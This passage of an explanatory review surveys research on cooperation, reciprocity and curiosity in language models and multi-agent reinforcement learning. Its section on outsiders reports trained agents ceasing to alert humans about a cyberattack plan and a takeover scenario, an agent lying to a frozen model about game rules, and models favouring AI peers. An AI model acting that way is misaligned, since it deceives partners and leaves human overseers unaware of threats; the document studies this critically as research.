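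The next table shows average cooperation with forty rounds visible. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claimant gets a bonus at the other's expense. For that game, the table shows the average claim on a scale from 0% (the lowest claim allowed) to 100% (the highest).

| Game | Cooperative choice | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contribute to the pot | 58% | 38% | 37% |
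| Common-pool resource | Take less from a shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Donation | Pay to benefit two other players | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit that everyone gets | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | Join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 40% | 67% | 62% |

The SFT and Aligned versions also cooperated less than Base in a trust game. On average, they earned fewer points than Base in the public goods and donation games, so shrewder play alone doesn't explain why they cooperated less.

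However, the Base averages are a poor guide to how kind pretrained models are. Three of the seven Base models (SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Llama-3.1) cooperated between 75% and 100% of the time in the first five games, almost regardless of the payoffs. But their average claims in the traveler's dilemma were only 4% to 33% of the way up the range. Favouring whichever option comes first could produce both results, if the prompts listed the cooperative action first and the claims from low to high. Mistral's Base version contributed and donated about half the time, which is close to what random choice would produce.

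Those three models account for most of the apparent loss of cooperation from post-training. Across the first five games, cooperation fell by an average of 27 percentage points between Base and SFT. Without the three models, it fell by 6 points, and in the public goods game it rose by 11. Some of the apparent loss of generosity is probably due to models starting to respond to the content of the question.

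The models' responses to payoffs support this reading. As the return on each contributed point in the public goods game fell from 0.8 to 0.4, cooperation fell by about 3 points in the Base models and 10 in the SFT and Aligned ones. Post-training made the models more responsive to incentives in this game, though not necessarily more inclined to help.

### Longer histories

In the earlier reciprocity model, a player who remembers more can sustain cooperation more easily. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. Seven models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with between 0 and 80 past rounds visible. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, cooperated in 92% of its prisoner's dilemma choices when it could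 see two rounds, but 21% when it could see 80.

To test whether cooperation declined because of the prompt's length or the history's content, the researchers kept 80 rounds of a trust game in view but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the content mattered. A long history keeps old defections in view, and a model that retaliates adds new ones. Asking models to decide without writing out their reasoning often reduced the decline too. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% when it had to reason first.

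*CoopShift* traces this decline through training. Increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by an average of 1 point in Base models, 8 in SFT models and 11 in Aligned models. At both later stages, cooperation fell more than in the Base version for six of the seven models, and most of the difference had appeared by the SFT stage. A Base model that nearly always picks the same option can't react to history, which makes the contrast look larger. Without the three models whose Base versions nearly always cooperate, the extra decline at SFT shrinks from about 7 points to 5.

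A model can react to past play without planning ahead. A player who cooperates only for future returns should stop in the last round. To test whether models do this, Liu and colleagues gave them identical records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the public goods game, this made almost no difference (74% cooperation in a final round, 73% otherwise). In the common-pool game, the prospect of another round raised restraint from 44% to 59%, and the effect grew from 6 points in Base models to 25 in Aligned ones. In the traveler's dilemma, the same prospect made the models less cooperative, lowering the average claim from 53% to 41%. Calculated reciprocity could explain the common-pool result, but not all three.

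They also found that testing a model with a single decision can be misleading. Aligned models contributed about 9 points more than SFT models in one-shot public goods games, but about 1 point less in repeated play with forty rounds visible. Training on raters' preferences may have taught the models to contribute generously at first, but not how to recover after a defection. This is only one possible explanation, because the training methods and results varied widely between models.

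### Reading a model's leaning layer by layer

Researchers can also look for cooperation inside a model. Meta's Llama-3-8B processes a prompt through 32 layers, and each layer adds to a running list of numbers. A final step converts that list into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies this step after every layer to estimate which word the model would output if it stopped there. The estimate is rough because the model was trained with the final step applied only after the last layer.

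Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, used the lens on a prisoner's dilemma. They compared only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect", scaled to total 100%. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, the first 24 layers favoured defecting. The probability of "Cooperate" then jumped to 95% near the end and fell to 39% at the last layer. In the pretrained version, it passed 60% by layer 13, climbed to about 99% and stayed there. They conclude that the model leaned towards cooperation before instruction tuning, which restrained it. They suggest that this leaning comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they didn't test this.

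The comparison covers only one pair of models from one small family. It also used an older set of prompts, which gave the instruction-tuned model a peak of about 80% instead of 95%. The printed prompt lists "Cooperate" before "Defect", so a preference for the first option could have contributed. *CoopShift* found a similar drop in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, which donated 81% to 93% of the time before post-training and about 15% after SFT. But the Base version of that model was one of the three with a suspiciously constant pattern, so the agreement doesn't show what the leaning is.

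The final readout doesn't reliably predict behaviour either. On prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-70B's readout was 82% in favour of cooperating, but the model defected almost every time in games with that instruction. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos list this as a match because they treat a score of zero as full cooperation, although by their own definition it means mutual defection.

Their more informative experiment changed the game's wording but kept its structure. Four instruction-tuned models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves and chose without writing out any reasoning. The table shows how often one of the two players cooperated.

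| Presentation | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named prisoner's dilemma, options "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed task, same options and payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unnamed task, same options, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Unnamed task, options "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

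The three larger models almost always cooperated when one option was called "Cooperate", even though the prompt told them to maximise their own payoff. When the options had neutral names, they cooperated about half the time or less. In six other social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, they cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also found a direction in Llama-3-8B's internal activity that controlled whether it cooperated. Setting the model's position along that direction at one layer moved the probability of cooperating from 0% to 93%. When they repeated the search with new prompts, they got a different direction, and setting the model's position along it in the same way had little effect. It therefore isn't clear what the first direction represents or how to find it again.

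### The internal features behind giving

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say, so the divider has no strategic reason to be generous. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, play the divider. The model gave away 46% on average, compared with about 28% for people in earlier experiments. It gave 49% when the prompt called it a generous decision maker and 22% when the prompt called it a selfish one, so its default behavior was close to its portrayal of a generous person.

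The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to see what changed inside the model. This is a second network that separates the model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total, that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one across nine versions of the wording.

They then changed the features directly. In one test, they kept the generous prompt but set some features to their values under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 327 features that were more active in quick associative or emotional judgements lowered it by only 1 point, and changing a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

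In another test, the researchers combined the differences between the two prompts into a single adjustment and applied it with a prompt that assigned no personality. Depending on its direction, the adjustment moved the model towards an equal split or towards giving nothing. It also worked in other games. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16% of its money, but it invested 43% when pushed towards generosity and 3% when pushed towards selfishness. Its contributions to public goods and its offers in bargaining also moved in the expected directions.

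This transfer suggests that the model doesn't rely on a separate memorised answer for each game. To check that the adjustment wasn't simply changing numbers, Zhang and colleagues applied it to three short reasoning puzzles, and the answers barely changed. This check is lenient because each puzzle has one correct answer, which leaves little room for a shift, whereas in the social games a larger number nearly always counts as more generous.

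In the same study, features that made strategic words such as "zero", "split" and "equal" more likely had a substantial effect on giving, while those linked to sentiment, with words such as "sad" and "fun", had little effect. In de Waal's account, animal altruism grew out of an emotional response to others' distress. The strategy features look more like rules for dividing money, although the words associated with a feature are only a rough guide to what it does. The study examined only the post-trained model, so it cannot establish which stage of training created these features.

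### Disposition, habit or familiarity with the game

Imitating human text could give a model a general disposition to cooperate, habits tied to particular words, or knowledge of what people do in famous experiments. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

- A disposition should survive a change of wording, and if it includes concern for others, the model should help more when helping does more good.
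- A verbal habit should weaken when the words change, even if the payoffs stay the same.
- Knowledge of an experiment should matter most when the model recognises the game. (It also makes cooperation harder to measure.)

Two games in *CoopShift* are the same apart from the size of the stakes and a fixed starting sum. In the three-player public goods game with a return of 0.5, a player who contributes loses 0.5 points and gives 0.5 to each of the others. In one version of the donation game, a player who donates gives up some amount, and two others each gain that same amount. The Aligned version of Zephyr-7B, a model built on Mistral, contributed in at least 80% of its choices in the first game but donated in only 14% in the second. (The published 90% for public goods is an average over groups of three and five, so the figure for groups of three can't be below 80%.) A general disposition to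 help would not produce such a gap.

The donation game can also test concern for others, because Liu and colleagues varied how much the other players gained while keeping the donor's cost the same. As the total benefit to others rose from 1.1 to 2.4 times the cost, cooperation rose by about 2 percentage points in SFT and Aligned models and did not change in Base models. A model that cared about the other players should have donated more as the benefit rose, and so should one that expected them to repay it. The SFT and Aligned models rarely donated, which may have hidden some sensitivity to the benefit, but Base models donated 54% of the time on average, so their rate had ample room to rise.

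Llama-3-8B's results look more like an effect of familiarity with a famous game. It nearly always defected in the named prisoner's dilemma but cooperated about half the time when the same payoffs appeared in an unnamed task. The named version also stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, but removing that sentence alone made no difference. The larger models' cooperation depended more on the option names, which suggests a habit of responding to particular words.

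On this evidence, imitation has given these models many cooperative habits and some knowledge of how people play the games, but not a stable disposition to cooperate. None of the four studies varied the pretraining text, so they can't separate the effect of text that shows cooperation in general from the effect of written accounts of the games.

Demonstrations can also teach cooperation that carries over to other games, though. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma, although the model had seen no examples from either game and the cooperative options had different names.

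The examples were chosen for their style of reasoning rather than their final decision, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to look for reasons to cooperate rather than to consider the future. It also played against copies of itself, so the results don't show whether it would keep cooperating with a partner that took advantage of it.

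## What multi-agent reinforcement learning reproduces

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn from reward at the same time, and each agent's actions affect the others' rewards. This looks more like animal social life than the other common ways to train AI do, because the agents can meet repeatedly, compete for food and retaliate. Yet agents that each maximise their own reward often learn to defect.

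### Why independent learners defect

Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and in each round either can cooperate by giving up 1 point to give the other 3. An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment. If the partner cooperates with probability y, the learner averages 3y − 1 points per round by cooperating and 3y by defecting. Defecting earns 1 point more whatever y is, so training makes both agents cooperate less.

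Repeated meetings could change this only if the partner's choices depended on the learner's. A network that starts with random parameters doesn't reciprocate. Once both agents mostly defect, one that tries cooperating loses a point and gets nothing back, like a lone reciprocator among cheats. Animals may have overcome this problem by living in family groups, which independent learners don't have.

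### Gathering apples and hunting in pairs

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent learners in two simple video games. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating or defecting is a course of action the agent has to learn, rather than a single choice between two options.

In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth a point each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. Agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removal lasted a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In another game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and both earn more if they are close together at the capture. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint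 capture was larger.

Leibo and colleagues also compared two sizes of neural network, which they interpret as a difference in cognitive capacity. Agents with the larger network defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. They suggest that extra capacity helps agents learn whichever behaviour is harder. In Gathering, that is defection, because hitting a moving rival takes much more skill than collecting apples peacefully. In Wolfpack, it is cooperation, because coordinating with a partner is harder than catching prey alone. Both games can produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the payoffs alone would not have predicted the difference.

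This is direct evidence that more capacity can increase or decrease cooperation, depending on the environment. But it comes from two games and very small networks, and the researchers did not test the explanation separately.

In both games, agents that valued later rewards more defected more. The reciprocity model gives such agents more reason to cooperate, but patience favours cooperation only when cooperating brings the later reward. In Gathering, patient agents probably defected more because the benefit of removing a rival arrives later, as the shooter collects apples undisturbed.

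### Sharing rewards

A developer can imitate kinship by adding s times the partner's payoff to each agent's own. With b = 3 and c = 1, training then favours helping when s is above 1/3, the same threshold as for relatedness.

The likeness to kinship is limited because full siblings are equally related to each other, while a developer can give one agent a stake in another's payoff without making the stake mutual. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) considers a prisoner's dilemma in which one agent receives the sum of both payoffs and its partner receives only its own. The equilibrium shifts to one in which the first agent cooperates and the second defects.

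Shared rewards also make it harder for an agent to learn which actions helped. If one agent in a group of ten does all the work, training also reinforces whatever the other nine were doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) warn in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that this problem grows with the number of agents, and that agents trained on a group reward fit too closely to their training partners.

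### Anticipating what a partner will learn

Another approach keeps the rewards selfish but lets an agent take account of how its partner learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster et al., 2017) introduced the best-known version, LOLA. An ordinary learner improves its expected reward against its partner's current parameters, whereas a LOLA agent does so against the parameters expected after the partner's next learning step and accounts for how its own behaviour affects that step.

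An invented example shows why this favours reciprocity. Suppose Bob's agent cooperates with probability y. Ann's agent cooperates with probability k after Bob's agent cooperates, and never after it defects. Over a long game with the same payoffs as before, Bob's agent averages (3k − 1)y points per round, so it learns to cooperate more whenever k is above 1/3. Ann's agent averages (3 − k)y, so if it treats y as fixed, it gains by lowering k and cooperating less often in return.

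A LOLA agent in Ann's position expects y to change by η(3k − 1), where η is how fast Bob's agent learns. It therefore tries to increase

(3 − k)[y + η(3k − 1)].

If k and y are both 0.5 and η is 0.1, the ordinary learner's reward falls at a rate of 0.5 as k rises, while the quantity above rises at a rate of 0.2, so the ordinary learner becomes less reciprocal and the LOLA agent becomes more reciprocal. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, the strategy that the reciprocators used in the earlier model.

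The counterpart in nature is repeated meetings between animals that learn from how others treat them. But an animal sees only its partner's behaviour, whereas LOLA needs the partner's parameters or a model of them. LOLA also assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022), which proposes a correction, describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a later method, M-FOS, lets an agent shape its opponent's learning without an explicit model of the opponent.

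Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without any special learning rule. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. These agents learned to cooperate with each other. Agents that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. The researchers traced the effect in three steps:

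1. An agent trained against the fixed strategies learned to work out which one it was facing and to adapt during the game.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that adaptable agent learned to extort it, by inducing it to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the reward.
3. When two extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

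Variety among partners mattered here, as it may in an animal population. But recognising partners, which supports cooperation in the reciprocity model, undermined it here. When the researchers told agents at the start what kind of partner they had, the agents defected, apparently because they no longer needed to learn from the partner's behaviour. The cooperation was a stand-off between two agents trying to exploit each other, so it gives no reason to expect kindness towards a partner that can't resist.

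Garcia Segura and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to show what happens when only one player anticipates the other's learning. Two ordinary learners playing the prisoner's dilemma ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each per round. The team then replaced one learner with a "shaper", which received running totals of past outcomes and updated its parameters only after its opponent had updated several times. The shaper averaged 3.96 points and its opponent 0.10.

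The same method helped both players when their interests were closer. In a stag hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, and the average reward was 1.30. With a shaper in the pair, both players averaged 3.96. The ability to influence a learner can therefore produce exploitation or cooperation, depending on the rewards.

### Leaving a partner, or hearing about one

Partner choice can discourage cheating even if nobody retaliates. Suppose agents abandon any partner that defects, and finding a new one takes T rounds. If cooperating gives the partner b = 3 points and takes c = 1 point from the cooperator, two cooperators get 2 points each in every round, while a cheat gets 3 points once every 1 + T rounds. If the search takes one round, the cheat averages 1.5 points per round, so cooperating is better. If a new victim is available immediately, the cheat averages 3, which is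 more than a cooperator gets.

An animal can take a season to find another mate or ally. A software agent may find another partner in milliseconds, so the threat of being left is much weaker unless someone limits access to new partners. In most training, the developer assigns the partners and neither side can leave.

Reputation supports cooperation when later partners learn how an agent treated earlier ones. In a population that helps everyone except known cheats, a cheat recognised by a fraction q of its partners averages 3(1 − q) points per round. A cooperator averages 2, so cooperating earns more when q is above 1/3. Animals can build a reputation only where others watch them or communicate about them. An online record can reach far more partners, but it stops deterring cheating if an agent can return under a new name.

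Language models do use such records. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies with arbitrary group labels. After ten rounds of sharing points, the agents favoured their own group mainly if they had seen its members favour each other. A label alone had little effect once giving away points left an agent worse off. When an individual's record conflicted with its group's, the stronger models relied on the individual's record. These results show that models respond to others' reputations, but not that they behave better to protect their own. Reputation could act as a training pressure only if an agent's past conduct affected its later rewards.

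### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes. In the economic model they started from, agent i in a group of N receives

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where r is a payoff and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalises having more, which they compare to guilt.

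In the example with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 3 while its partner gets −1. Guilt reduces the defector's score to 3 − 4β. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so cooperating with a cooperator scores higher if β is above 1/4. Cooperating with a defector still lowers the agent's score. An agent with enough guilt therefore does best by matching its partner, whereas one with a large enough share in its partner's reward does best by always helping.

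The researchers tested groups of five agents in two games, adapting the formula to compare recent running totals of reward:

- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Ordinary learners failed to sustain this. When all five agents had guilt, two of them consistently cleaned, and the group earned much more. Envy did not help.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so a greedy group can strip an area permanently. Agents could fine each other 50 points at a cost of 1. A single envious agent among the five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the others for taking too much. The fines also wasted a lot of reward.

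Both feelings worked by giving agents early feedback about a distant consequence. An agent that overharvests may not connect its action with the empty orchard much later, but it receives the penalty immediately. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

Inequity aversion resembles the human sense of fairness, which probably evolved under pressure to sustain cooperation. Hughes and colleagues wrote this motive into their agents' reward, so their results show what it can do but not that training would produce it. They leave open whether simulated evolution could. They also found that agents with guilt, a penalty for earning more than others, were easy to exploit, and that guilt worked well only when most of the group had it.

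### Language models trained against each other

Language models start with cooperative habits from human text, so they might avoid the mutual defection that independent learners end up in. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against copies of itself, and training rewarded each player only for its own points. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the researchers removed the game's name and called the options A and B, which reduces the effect of familiarity. All the models began by earning more than the payoff for mutual defection but fell to it during training, so their cooperative habits evidently did not survive rewards that worked against them.

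The most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, two players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other player. The players exchange messages, then propose at the same time how many coins to take. Both do best over time if they tell the truth and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. Models trained on their own reward told the truth about their hands but demanded all the coins anyway.

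Piche and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One rewarded each player with the sum of both players' points (s = 1). The other, Advantage Alignment, is a successor to LOLA, which is impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Advantage Alignment reinforces actions that benefit the partner if the game has so far gone better than expected for the agent, and actions that harm the partner if it has gone worse.

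The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but a greedy agent could easily exploit them. Measured by that summed reward, this was not a failure, because the pair's total of 68.1 was higher than the 55 that two greedy agents earn. Kinship doesn't usually leave animals so exposed because they spend most of their help on relatives, whereas these agents had trained only with partners who shared their reward.

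Advantage Alignment produced agents whose behavior was closer to reciprocity, including against a partner that was still learning. When the researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it to maximize its own reward, the new agent learned to cooperate. A new agent trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort, learned to cheat. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and took fewer coins. The larger model's size did not prevent this, but because it was frozen, it could not learn from its losses.

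The method is not reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down into malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards. These tests varied the partner but kept the game the same, so they provide little evidence about transfer to new dilemmas.

Social training can also improve a skill without improving behaviour. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), models practised games in which some players hide which side they are on. They became better at identifying hidden roles and predicting others' decisions, skills that can help a player deceive as well as cooperate. How their social behaviour changed depended on the reward.

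### Cooperation with outsiders

If a model meets only copies of itself in training, a habit of helping everyone earns exactly the same reward as a habit of helping only those who write as it does. Training therefore can't favour the first habit over the second, and the model's behaviour will differ only when it meets someone else. Reciprocity won't protect human outsiders either if they can't return favours or retaliate.

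The Advantage Alignment agents treated some partners differently. With agents trained on summed rewards, which hardly ever retaliated, they scored 44.9 points per round while their partners scored 37.1. That is milder than outright greed, but it's a poor sign for anyone who has to depend on such an agent and can't retaliate.

Models may also begin with a preference for other AI systems. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models favour AI peers when deciding whose answer to go along with. It also raises the possibility, which it did not test, that rewarding agents for collaboration would strengthen this preference.

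The closest test of outsiders is *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight others as specialists. All the copies used the same parameters, which the researchers compare to a gene pool. Training reinforced or discouraged all the copies' actions according to one collective reward. The chief executive could fire specialists, but this was not partner choice in the biological sense, because a fired specialist's actions still earned the collective reward.

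If shared rewards worked like very close kinship, one might expect the copies to become generous to each other in general. Zarov and colleagues tested this at ten points in training, using games that were not part of it:

- In a public goods game without punishment, average contributions were about 50% of each player's points at step 50, rose to 81% at step 100, fell to 31% at step 150 and returned to about 50% by the end. With punishment available, they stayed between 94% and 97%.
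- In a stag hunt, the share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Agents increasingly cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff, not self-interest.
- In a contest between two teams, the share of tokens spent on harming the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to between 10% and 12%. Agents mostly kept the saved tokens or gave them to their own team. A pool that benefited both teams never received more than 1%.

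Training on a collective reward therefore did not create a general disposition to cooperate, even among copies. Cooperation persisted where the rules enforced it or where it benefited the agents within the game, but weakened where it depended on trust. The decline in hostility between teams is encouraging, but the teams did not become generous to each other.

Zarov and colleagues also tested whether the agents would alert humans outside the group. In one scenario, the agents could take control from a human committee. In another, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. This second scenario was modelled on a real incident in which AI agents coordinated an attack and none alerted a human. No agent seized control or joined the attack at any stage, but reporting fell sharply. Agents reported the cyberattack plan to the human evaluation team in 77% of runs at step 50, but in only 0% to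 3% from step 150 onward. In the takeover scenario, agents made a report or complaint in all runs at step 50, but in at most 7% from step 100 onward.

Reporting did not decline everywhere. When the agents had to decide whether to sign a falsified safety report, at least 99% refused throughout. The share that also reported it to the regulator fell from 68% to below 40%, recovered to 68%, and ended at 53%.

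Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents stopped reporting because training never rewarded them for contacting anyone outside the organisation. This explanation fits the argument about copies, but it is only a hypothesis. The tests follow a single training run and begin at step 50, so they can't separate the effect of the collective reward from the effects of the tasks or longer training. The researchers plan to reward external reporting in future training, which would test this hypothesis more directly.

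## Curiosity in trained systems

An agent that learns from reward has to try an action to find out whether it brings a reward. Developers have several ways to make an agent try new actions.

### Rewards for exploring

The simplest method is chance. The agent acts at random a small part of the time, say 5%, and otherwise does whatever has worked best so far. This works when rewards are close by, but not when the agent needs a long run of correct actions. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, mention that a long jump in the video game Super Mario Bros can require the same choice up to 12 times in a row, with 14 actions available each time. An agent choosing at random would repeat one particular action 12 times about once in 57 trillion tries. (In training, their program held each choice for six steps, which makes the jump far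 more likely.)

Developers can also give the agent a bonus for reaching rare states. A common version is β/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that state, so the bonus is β on the first visit and a tenth of that on the hundredth. Counting works badly for an agent whose input is camera images, because hardly any image repeats exactly.

Pathak and colleagues instead rewarded their agent for being wrong. A network predicts what will happen after each action, and the agent receives

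bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted next state − actual next state‖².

The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers that describe the states, and η sets the size of the bonus. As the predictions for a place improve, its bonus shrinks and the agent does better by going elsewhere. An agent trained on this bonus alone crossed a significant part of Mario's first level. It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

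Unpredictable noise can trap such an agent. Suppose a television in one room shows 100 pixels, each randomly 0 or 1 at every step. The best possible prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so with η = 1, watching the television earns 12.5 points per step forever. A new room earns 40 points on the first visit, 20 on the second and 10 on the third, so after two visits the agent earns more by watching the television.

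Greater learning ability doesn't help here, because a faster learner ends up watching the static sooner. If a slower learner's error in the new room falls by only a tenth per visit, the room gives it more reward than the television for 12 visits.

Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- Pathak and colleagues made predictions only about features that help to work out which action the agent took. Leaves moving in the wind reveal nothing about the agent's actions, so they drop out. But if the agent can change the television's channel, the picture does depend on its actions, and some of the noise may return.
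- Another method trains several predictors and rewards the agent where they disagree. *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity* (2022), a survey, reports that this allows exploration in environments with random events. In the example, all the predictors would settle on 0.5 for every pixel, so the television would earn nothing.
- A reward for learning progress pays the agent for the fall in its error. The new room earns 40 − 20 = 20 points between the first two visits, while the television earns 12.5 − 12.5 = 0. Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to measure learning progress in 2017. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes one, and still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem.

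In all these cases, the agent explores because a person wrote a reward for exploring, and the details of that reward determine whether it investigates rooms or watches static. Its curiosity comes from the training environment, and its ability affects only how quickly it runs out of things it is rewarded for exploring.

### Exploration without a bonus

Competition can make agents try new things even when they aren't rewarded for novelty. Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the search began. Each solution created a new problem for the other team. The agents in the previous section, which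 learned to extort cooperation from each other, also changed because their partners did.

Training on many different tasks can also produce exploration, if information gained early is useful later in the same task. Suppose each task is a machine with ten buttons, one of which gives a point per press. The correct button differs from machine to machine, and the agent gets 20 presses. An agent that always presses the same button scores 2 points on average. An agent that tries each button in turn needs an average of 5.5 presses to find the correct one, then keeps pressing it, and scores 15.5 points on average. Training on total points therefore teaches the agent to search first. With only one press per machine, searching gains nothing, just as an animal with few days left gains nothing from trying a new food.

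Agents trained this way explore only because exploring leads to reward. An agent with ten buttons looks curious while it searches for the one that gives points, but once it has found that button, it has no reason to press the other nine.

### Language models against human players

Language model training usually includes no bonus for curiosity. However, the training text contains a great deal about curious people, and some models have also been trained on tasks that require searching. Researchers have compared the models' behaviour with that of humans in games that players win by exploring well.

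The standard test is the bandit, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave commercial models two bandits that people had played in earlier studies. One had two options with fixed averages and lasted 10 rounds. The other had four options whose averages drifted over 300 rounds. The researchers assumed that a player picks option k with a probability proportional to

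exp(β[Q + φS + ρR]),

where Q is the player's estimate of the payoff, S is how uncertain that estimate is, and R is 1 if the player chose the same option last time and 0 otherwise. A positive φ means that the player seeks out uncertain options, which psychologists call directed exploration. A low β means that the player chooses more at random.

In the short game, models that wrote out their reasoning showed more directed exploration, in some cases as much as people or more. In the long game, reasoning raised φ for most models, but they still showed almost no directed exploration. People had the lowest losses in that game, though some models came close with reasoning.

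In a bandit task, players gather evidence and use it through the same choices. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then named the biased one. The 46 people who completed the experiment were right in about 61% of games, as was the best model, while a perfect player would be right in 67.8%. The researchers split each player's shortfall into a loss from poor sampling and a loss from drawing the wrong conclusion from the samples. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at sampling.

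Ability can matter more in open-ended games. In Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones, but only about 1.3% of combinations work. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models with data from 29,493 people. In 500 attempts, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1 discovered 9 elements and the 70-billion-parameter version discovered 25. GPT-4o discovered 35, people 42, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 177. Most of the models favoured elements they had seldom used, while people and o1 also favoured elements likely to open up further combinations. Size and reasoning both seem to help, but players have published the game's recipes online, so a larger model may also remember more of them.

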